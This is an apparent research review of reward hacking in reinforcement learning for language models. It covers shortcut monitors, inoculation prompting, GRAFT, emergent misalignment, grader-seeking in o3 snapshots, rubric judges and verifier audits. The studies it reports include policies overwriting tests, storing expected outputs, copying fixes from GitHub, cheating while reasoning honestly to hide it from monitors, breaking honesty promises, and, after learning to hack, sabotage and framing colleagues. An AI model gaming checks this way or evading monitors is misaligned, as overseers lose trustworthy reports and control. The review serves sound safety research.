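Zeng and colleagues leave the effect on reinforcement learning for future work. A policy in training usually can't read the verifier's code, but it receives a verdict on each of its many attempts. It may therefore be better at exploiting a hardened verifier than an attacker with no help, but worse than one that can see the code.

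### Monitoring how the policy passes

The Qwen team added a monitor that checks the full record of each attempt for a list of suspicious patterns, such as opening the published fix, and a match lowers the reward.

The team updated the list after each training interval. It sampled recent attempts, favouring those that had passed or had triggered the monitor, and an AI reviewer searched them for new shortcuts. Recurring shortcuts were added to the list for the next interval. The table compares the resulting policy with the one trained without a monitor, which had come to rely heavily on shortcuts. A "clean" pass is one that didn't trigger the monitor.

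| Benchmark | Clean passes, no monitor | Clean passes, monitor | Shortcut passes, no monitor | Shortcut passes, monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 36.5% | 65.0% | 41.4% | 0.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 50.7% | 66.3% | 23.8% | 0.8% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 33.4% | 50.3% | 20.6% | 0.1% |
| Average | 40.2% | 60.5% | 28.6% | 0.6% |

The average pass rate, counting both clean and shortcut passes, fell from 68.8% to 61.1%. A developer who looked only at test results would have chosen the policy that cheated. The 20-point rise in clean passes suggests that the unmonitored policy had been taking shortcuts on many tasks that it could have learned to solve.

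This is the best published evidence that developers can control verifier exploits during training, but the same monitor was used to train the policy and to evaluate it. If the policy had learned a shortcut that wasn't on the list, its passes would have counted as clean. A stronger test would use newly reported bugs with no published fix, or have people check a sample of the clean passes. Wong and colleagues found that penalizing what a monitor flags can teach a policy exploits that the monitor misses, and *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found the same.

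The updated list illustrates the Qwen team's argument that no fixed reward stays effective. Developers must keep maintaining both verifiers and reward models, but the fixes still differ. The Qwen team could add a described pattern to a list, while MiniMax had to recalibrate a network.

### Letting a policy cheat without learning to cheat

Some researchers accept that a reward will have loopholes and try to limit what a policy learns from them. In inoculation prompting, developers change the training instructions to openly ask for the unwanted behaviour, then remove that request when people use the model. They hope the policy will learn to cheat when asked rather than in general.

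Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested this by training models on examples, without reinforcement learning. For instance, to keep models from learning to write code that worked only on the provided tests, they changed the training prompts to request such code. Across four settings, the models picked up less of the unwanted behaviour and kept most of the desired skills. Instructions that drew out more of the behaviour before training gave better protection afterwards, so developers can screen candidate instructions without training a model on each one.

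The method seems to tie the behaviour to a context without removing it. A separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), trained models on insecure code while instructing them to act as a malicious, evil assistant. The models behaved normally with ordinary instructions, but telling them "You are evil" brought the bad behaviour back. "You write insecure code" and even "You write secure code" also brought it back to some degree. This matters for coding assistants, whose instructions nearly always mention code.

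Inoculation also appears to depend on having the instructions present during training. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tried to implant the same idea beforehand by training a model on artificial documents describing reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model stated this belief when asked and held to it in debate, but it still became misaligned after learning to hack. Models given the idea in their training instructions scored about the same on misalignment as models that had never learned to hack.

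Ward and colleagues took a different approach in October 2026 with a method called GRAFT, which adds two small groups of new neurons throughout the network, one meant for wanted behaviour and the other for unwanted behaviour. Training changes only the second group when a monitor flags an attempt, and both groups otherwise. In parallel, the policy trains in a similar environment without the loophole, with only the first group switched on. The developers delete the second group after training. Because the monitor never affects the reward, the policy earns no extra reward for evading it.

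The researchers tested GRAFT on Qwen3-8B, using a game in which the policy combines given numbers to reach a target. The policy returned its solution and the code that tested it, so it could cheat by replacing the test, removing one of the rules, or substituting an easier puzzle. The monitor detected only the first kind of cheating. Without any safeguard, the policy replaced the test in most attempts. With a penalty for flagged attempts, it stopped replacing the test but removed a rule in about 26% of attempts. With GRAFT, cheating of all kinds fell almost to zero once the second group of neurons was removed. When the policy had no opportunity to cheat, its success rate was also about 16 percentage points higher than before training.

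Inoculation prompting reduced cheating in this game but didn't eliminate it, and it left the policy worse at the puzzles than GRAFT did. In a variant where only half the prompts allowed cheating, the two methods did equally well.

These experiments are small. Ward and colleagues used reinforcement learning only on models with 135 million to 8 billion parameters, and only on tasks that took a single reply. They trained their largest model, with 32 billion parameters, on recorded examples of coding agents instead. GRAFT also needs a monitor that catches some of the cheating and, in its main form, a similar environment without the loophole. The policy still cheats throughout training, which is tolerable in a number puzzle but could be dangerous for agents that can reach real systems.

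### What a policy learns from exploiting a verifier

These methods matter because a policy that learns to exploit a loophole may also learn harmful behaviour. In November 2025, Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, where "emergent misalignment" means harmful behaviour in situations unlike the training tasks. Rogero's summary is that after a model learned to reward hack, it became drastically more likely to deceive, interfere with monitoring and sabotage safety research. Later preference training removed the behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks, so testing only in chats would have missed the remaining problem.

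Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, describe Anthropic's design and repeat it with open models at the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic taught the model about the loopholes, either by describing them in its instructions or by training it on artificial documents about them. It then trained the model with reinforcement learning on coding tasks from its real training that contained those loopholes, and tested it in six unrelated situations. A model that had to discover the loopholes itself might have learned them later or not at all. Outsiders also can't repeat the experiment on Claude.

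Golechha and colleagues used Olmo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters and OpenAI's open models with 20 and 120 billion. They built three loopholes into a set of programming contest problems and trained some models without the loopholes for comparison. When the instructions described the loopholes and told the models not to use them, all four models still learned to cheat in most runs. When the models learned about the loopholes only from documents, both Olmo models learned to cheat and both OpenAI models did not.

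The misalignment was much less consistent than the cheating. In the runs that used only documents, the Olmo models' average rate of misaligned behaviour across the six tests was between 5.7% and 12.8%. Nearly 11 of the 12.8 points in the highest score came from one test, in which the model framed a colleague 65% of the time. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo model was clearly more misaligned than its comparison model, but the difference was less certain for the smaller one. For two models, the documents alone increased misalignment before any reinforcement learning, which Anthropic had not seen. OpenAI's largest open model became less misaligned in an accidental combination of the two set-ups.

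The researchers also found a possible problem with KL penalties. With a stronger penalty, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model more often tried to solve the problem honestly in its reasoning and then cheated in its answer. This would make cheating harder to detect by reading a model's reasoning.

A policy might instead learn to pursue whatever the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports the July 2026 experiment with o3, which pointed that way. The tendency is hard to observe directly, because a policy that pursues the grader's approval behaves exactly like one that pursues the intended goal whenever the grader rewards the right thing.

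The researchers therefore changed what models believed about the grader. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of artificial documents, such as news articles and company memos, stating that the grader preferred one thing and OpenAI's leadership the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If the two copies behaved differently, each following the preference its documents gave for the grader, then their beliefs about the grader must have been influencing them. Many of the preferences concerned trivial choices, such as single or double quotation marks in code, so that neither option was better. The researchers tested the method on models deliberately trained to please the grader, users or the leadership, and it correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please.

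They then tested snapshots from the reinforcement learning of OpenAI's o3, taken before any safety training. In one test, the model had to break a promise of honesty to a supervisor to complete its task. A late snapshot broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they said it rewarded honesty. For an earlier snapshot, the figures were 40% and 24%. Across 14 coding tests, the grader's influence on code style generally grew as training continued, while the influence of other authorities on one another's cases changed little.

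Training a model to exploit tests seemed to make it adapt more to its grader. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b shifted its behaviour by an average of 33 percentage points towards what it believed the grader wanted. A version that others had trained to exploit tests shifted by 86 points.

The findings apply to coding tasks and to snapshots without safety training, so the released o3 may behave differently. The beliefs were false and implanted through documents. The growth in the grader's influence varied between tests. Both versions of the documents made the earlier snapshot break its promise less often than it had before the documents were introduced, so they may have had side effects.

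If the result holds more widely, patching a verifier removes the opportunity to cheat but may not change the policy's tendency to do so. A policy that follows the grader rather than the intended task would still earn full reward from a perfect verifier. Developers would see the difference only where there was no grader or where a new one had a flaw.

### Whether preference rewards teach the same thing

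Exploiting a preference reward can also affect behaviour beyond the training tasks. GPT-5.1's successors mentioned goblins even when they weren't using the personality whose reward had encouraged such mentions. But this habit is much milder than sabotage or framing a colleague, and OpenAI's account of it doesn't describe any effect on honesty.

Models can also learn to pursue what a reward model scores highly. Højmark and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers used artificial documents to tell a model what reward models scored highly, and the model then acted accordingly. They suggest that a model trained mostly on conversations may be most aware of what earns reward in conversations, just as a model trained on tests is most aware of what earns reward in coding tasks.

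Comparisons between finished models are weak evidence that training against verifiers has a worse effect on agents than training against learned reward models. In Thaman's benchmark, DeepSeek-V3 exploited 0.6% of tasks and R1-Zero 13.9%, though both were built from the same base model. V3's training included a learned reward model, while R1-Zero trained only against verifiers. But V3 was also trained on example responses, unlike R1-Zero. The benchmark also tests the kind of task on which verifiers reward shortcuts, so a policy that had learned to flatter people could still score well.

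Wong and colleagues came closer to a direct comparison by training the same 4-billion-parameter model in different environments. In one, it could overwrite the tests for its code. In another, it answered medical questions and could earn half the reward by agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. The model learned to exploit both loopholes. However, the researchers rewarded agreement with a hand-written rule rather than a learned preference model, and they mainly measured how often the model used each loophole and how well it did the task.

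The work on inoculation suggests a possible reason the effects might differ. Models told during training that cheating was acceptable caused much less harm elsewhere when they learned to cheat, which suggests that a model's understanding of its own conduct affects what it learns. Overwriting a test is easy to recognize as cheating, but writing longer replies isn't, so a model rewarded for longer replies may learn little else. Agreeing with a wrong diagnosis falls between the two, because the model may know that the patient is mistaken. A fair comparison would train one copy of a model to exploit a learned preference reward and another to exploit a test suite to the same degree, then give both the six misalignment tests that Anthropic used.

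## Which research on reward exploitation matters when training relies on verifiers

Nobody has compared the exploitation of a preference reward with the exploitation of a test suite under equal conditions, and the evidence supports three research priorities. One is to give preference reward models little attention, because labs train against them only briefly. Another is to keep studying learned rewards, because rubric judges and many answer checkers are also learned. The third is to look for faults in tasks, tests and graders before a policy exploits them.

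### The case that reward models are now marginal

The published recipes mostly limit preference training to a few hundred steps, and the law that Aouad and colleagues proposed implies that much more preference data would help little. Some developers, including DeepSeek, have also replaced the reward model with written rubrics. *EvoLM* (2026) points out that people can inspect these rubrics.

The exploits that developers now report also come largely from sources other than learned reward models. General Reasoning trained Avalon-M1-Mini, a model with 120 billion parameters, to work in teams of agents across 147 training environments. The examples of cheating in *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) involve leaked answers, weak tests and faulty scoring formulas.

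This argument explains where the compute goes better than it explains what users notice. R1's chat scores jumped in the stage that included 400 steps with preference rewards, and one badly weighted signal helped make GPT-4o sycophantic, so a reward that takes little compute can still change a model a great deal. Methods developed for reward models may also work on the judges that are replacing them.

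### Choosing which outputs to label

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, October 2026) presents one such method, for a developer who has a cheap scorer and can afford expert labels for only a few outputs. The developer uses the labels to correct the scorer, then trains against it. Developers commonly label typical outputs from the current model, but the scorer's worst errors may be on outputs that the model rarely writes now and that training will make common.

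The researchers bound the quality lost by training against the corrected scorer instead of the truth:

loss ≤ (λ/2) × coverage × error

λ is the inverse of the KL penalty's weight, as in the filter formula. The error is the variance of the gap between the corrected score and the true score, measured on outputs like those the experts labelled. Coverage is the largest ratio between an output's probability under any policy that training might produce and its share of the labelled sample. If training could make an output common and the sample almost never includes it, coverage is so large that the bound guarantees nothing.

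Envelope sampling chooses which outputs to label so that coverage is as small as possible in the worst case, assuming the truth lies within a set distance of the current scorer. In practice, the developer trains a policy against the uncorrected scorer, draws outputs from it, and keeps the rarer ones more often. Experts then label the outputs that were kept.

In one test, a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters answered trivia questions after a user had stated a wrong answer, and the scorer rewarded agreeing with the user. Optimizing against the uncorrected scorer raised the model's error rate from 3.1% to 37.7%. Correcting the scorer with 256 labels on typical answers left the error rate above 33%, because 97% of those labels went to correct answers. With 256 envelope labels, the error rate fell to 2.1%.

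The other test involved actually training a small model to write clinical notes from doctor-patient conversations. The judge rewarded notes that recorded vital signs, so it overrated notes that invented them. A stronger model rewrote the judge's rubric after seeing eight labelled notes. When the eight were typical, training raised the share of notes with three or more invented vital signs from 1.6% to 19.8%. When they were envelope samples, the share fell to 1.0%, though overall quality rose only from 0.651 to 0.658.

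A language model, not physicians, supplied the reference labels for the notes. The assumption about how far the scorer is from the truth usually can't be checked. The scorer in both tests was also a language model judge, so the evidence for this offshoot of reward model research is about judges.

### Rubrics that change with the policy

The strongest reason to continue the older line of work is that policies trained against rubric judges can reproduce its central result. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6, which cost 20 times as much, grade the policy's answers to a separate set of questions. The policy's science score from Sonnet peaked at 67.5% near step 200 and fell to about 46% by step 600. Mahmoud and colleagues had seen their science score level off over a shorter run.

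Yang and colleagues then left out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step, so that the policy could not rely on any one of them. In science, this raised the average score the stronger judge gave late in training from 50.4% to about 57%. The score still fell at least 16 points from its peak.

A newer judge doesn't remove the problem. In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion and deleted the content it required. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit to 82.0% of them, and GPT-5.4-mini to 69.8%. In one case, a rubric required the policy to ask where a patient lived. The policy wrote only that guidelines differ between regions, and the judge marked the criterion as met.

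Several methods published in 2026 therefore revise the rubric during training. After each stage, Fan and Yoon's system collects the policy's recent answers and rewrites vague criteria, for example changing "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location". It accepts a rewrite only if it keeps the original meaning and agrees better with reference judgments on held-out cases. The system also gives more weight to the kinds of criteria the policy fails most often, but limits the weights so that a minor criterion can't outweigh an essential one. Compared with a fixed judge, the full system raised accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research, by 6 to 20 points.

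Another reason to revise rubrics is that fixed ones stop distinguishing between answers. In *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the policy answers each question both with and without seeing the rubric. A model then tightens any criterion that every answer meets and relaxes any that no answer meets, even when the policy has seen the rubric. The method also teaches the policy from its rubric-guided answers. Qwen3-4B trained this way averaged 61.9 over seven benchmarks, compared with 59.4 after standard rubric training and 45.4 before training.

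Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, train one model both to answer questions and to write rubrics. They first tried switching between the two jobs on a fixed schedule, but by step 1,000, all the answers in 44% of the groups received the same reward, so those groups gave the policy no training signal. Their method instead switches to rubric writing only when rewards have bunched together. It then rewards the model for rubrics that widen the gap between two old answers in favor of the one the previous rubric preferred. This restores a training signal, but if the previous rubric preferred the worse answer, a rubric that corrected the mistake would lose reward.

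*RubricArmor* (2026) raises a more general objection, that a rubric revised during training can respond only to behaviour the policy has already produced. It instead simulates exploitation and repairs the rubric before training starts. Neither approach helps much if the judge misapplies a clear criterion, and both Zhang's and Chen's teams kept the judge fixed. Updating a rubric is much like retraining a reward model between rounds of preference training, with the advantage that a person can read the changes.

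### Auditing tests and graders

Audits require few resources and produce concrete results. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked a language model to write patches that would pass a task's tests without solving the problem. Rajan then ran each passing patch and the real fix on the same 6 to 12 inputs, and counted a task as hackable if the two behaved differently.

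The first version, from June 2026, reported that 28.6% of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks were hackable. Rajan later lowered this to 22.4%, because the only passing patches on three tasks were copies of the real fix or equivalent to it. A stronger attacker, Claude Sonnet 5.5, raised the share to 57.8% when it had seen part of the real fix and to 32.0% when it had not. On R2E-Gym, a set of training tasks, between 2 and 4 of 16 were hackable. The SWE-bench checks cost $14.36 in model fees.

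These shares measure weaknesses in the tests, and policies exploit only some of them. Rajan examined 873 passing attempts that other researchers had used to train an open coding agent, and a model reviewer judged 6.9% of them to be wrong fixes. In a more recent public set, the figure was 2.3%. A policy that trains against the same tests for thousands of steps might find more of the weaknesses.

Hackable tasks are harder to repair than to detect. A language model judge rated 7 of 8 hackable tasks as repaired by new tests, but running the tests confirmed only one repair. Even after the maintainers of SWE-bench Pro spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 of its 731 tasks, Rajan's attacker found wrong patches that passed on 23 of 100 tasks sampled from the repaired benchmark. However, Rajan later produced tests that, when run, rejected 290 of 324 wrong fixes in the first agent's training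 data.

In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) tests verifiers by fuzzing, a software-testing method that feeds a program many odd inputs to see where it fails. Ray's program generates wrong answers of known kinds, such as two contradictory final answers or a tool call with the wrong arguments, and records which ones a verifier accepts. Verifiers with deliberate bugs accepted 83% of the wrong maths answers, 87% of the wrong tool calls and 56% of the wrong programs. Stricter versions accepted none of the same cases. A simple search found an exploit in the faulty maths verifier within two attempts in 94 of 100 trials. The study ran on an ordinary computer without a GPU.

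Because Ray planted the bugs and wrote the strict versions, those percentages don't show how common such faults are. The better test used an existing tool, Math-Verify, which accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers. All ten contained the right number but no clearly marked final answer, so accepting them is an error only if the developer requires one.

An audit before training also misses problems. Zarov and colleagues checked their environments in advance, then reviewed between 10,000 and 100,000 attempts every one to three days during the run. They made 305 fixes and found that 60 environments had been showing the policy some form of the reference answer. On one set of coding tasks, after they removed later changes from the project histories, 24 of 66 attempts fetched the code from GitHub instead. Those attempts scored 0.58 on average, against 0.05 for the rest. In another environment, where agents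 had to write a compiler, one stored the expected outputs of the public test programs in a table. It scored 1,247, while the best legitimate attempt scored 289.

The number of loopholes alone is a poor measure of the harm they do. Zhang ran the training experiment that Rajan had called for in the first version of the paper and found that MBPP's weak tests barely harmed the policy. Auditors would help developers more by ranking loopholes by how many tasks share them, because a policy can more easily learn a trick that works everywhere.

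### One policy, three rewards

A single experiment could show how far the findings about one kind of reward apply to the others. Researchers would train copies of the same policy on the same tasks against a preference reward model, a rubric judge and a test suite, and score all three with a measure that none of them trained on. Existing studies supply parts of this:

| Study | Rewards compared | Independent measure | Length of run |
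|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | Verifier and reward model | Standard benchmarks, with a language model judging chat | 60 updates |
| Arunkumar and colleagues | Exact check and seven faulty verifiers | The exact check | 150 steps |
| Zhang | Weak tests and extended tests | Extended tests | 400 steps |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | Weak and strong rubric judges | Panel of three models | 475 steps |
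| Yang and colleagues | Full rubric and randomly reduced rubrics | Stronger judge | 600 steps |

None of them puts all three rewards on the same tasks, and none runs for long enough to show which reward fails first.

Programming tasks would suit the comparison because people can compare two programs, a judge can grade them against a rubric, and tests can check them. The independent measure could combine a large hidden test suite with Rajan's side-by-side check against a reference solution. This measure would favour the policy trained on tests, so people would also need to review a sample of programs without knowing which policy wrote them.

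A language model would be a risky substitute for those people. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), rubric training lowered the scores of medical answers on physician-written criteria by 8.2 points when the grader was a judge from the same family as the training judge, and by 28.1 points when it was DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

Giving each policy the same number of updates is not enough to match the compute. GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers that all pass their tests, but a reward model almost never gives identical scores, and GRPO rescales even a gap of 0.01 to full strength. The same number of steps could therefore optimize much harder against the reward model than against the tests. Researchers should plot the independent measure against updates, KL divergence and GPU hours, including the hours spent on scoring.

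They should also sample each policy equally often. Tu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, re-tested one model by averaging its scores over 32 answers per question. One of its published scores was nearly 9 points too high and another was 6.4 points too low. These errors are much larger than the effect Zhang reported, which was a fraction of a point.

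A lab could afford this experiment. Yin and colleagues used about 24 GPU hours per run to train a model with 4 billion parameters for 60 updates. At that rate, a run as long as R1-Zero's would take about 4,200 GPU hours. Testing three rewards with five runs each would take about 62,000 GPU hours, which would cost about $125,000 at the rental price DeepSeek assumed. Longer answers and an expensive judge would add to that.

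If training against the reward model and the rubric judge lowered quality but training against the tests did not, it would make sense to study the two learned scorers together. If quality held steady in training against the tests and then dropped suddenly once the policy found a loophole, most of the effort should go to audits during training. Smooth declines with all three would suggest that Gao and colleagues' approach also applies to verifiers.

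### What labs could disclose

AI companies already have some of the missing evidence. The most useful figure would be the share of reinforcement learning compute used to train on each kind of reward: scores set by a program alone, by a model comparing answers with a reference, by a rubric judge and by a preference model. Labs should report these shares by both GPU hours and number of answers, since long reasoning inflates the hours.

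For preference training, outsiders need to know the number of steps, the final KL divergence, and why the lab stopped. A lab that stopped at step 400 because quality had begun to fall has learned something different from one that stopped because the chat scores were good enough.

The share of rewarded attempts that used an exploit, reported at intervals through a run, would show whether repairs keep up with the exploits the policy finds. Gupta and Joshi recommend similar reporting in research papers, including the verifier's error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training, and an independent reward alongside the training reward. The Qwen team and General Reasoning have shown that companies can publish much of this without revealing their training tasks. The number of exploits found depends on how hard the company looked, so companies should also report how they searched.
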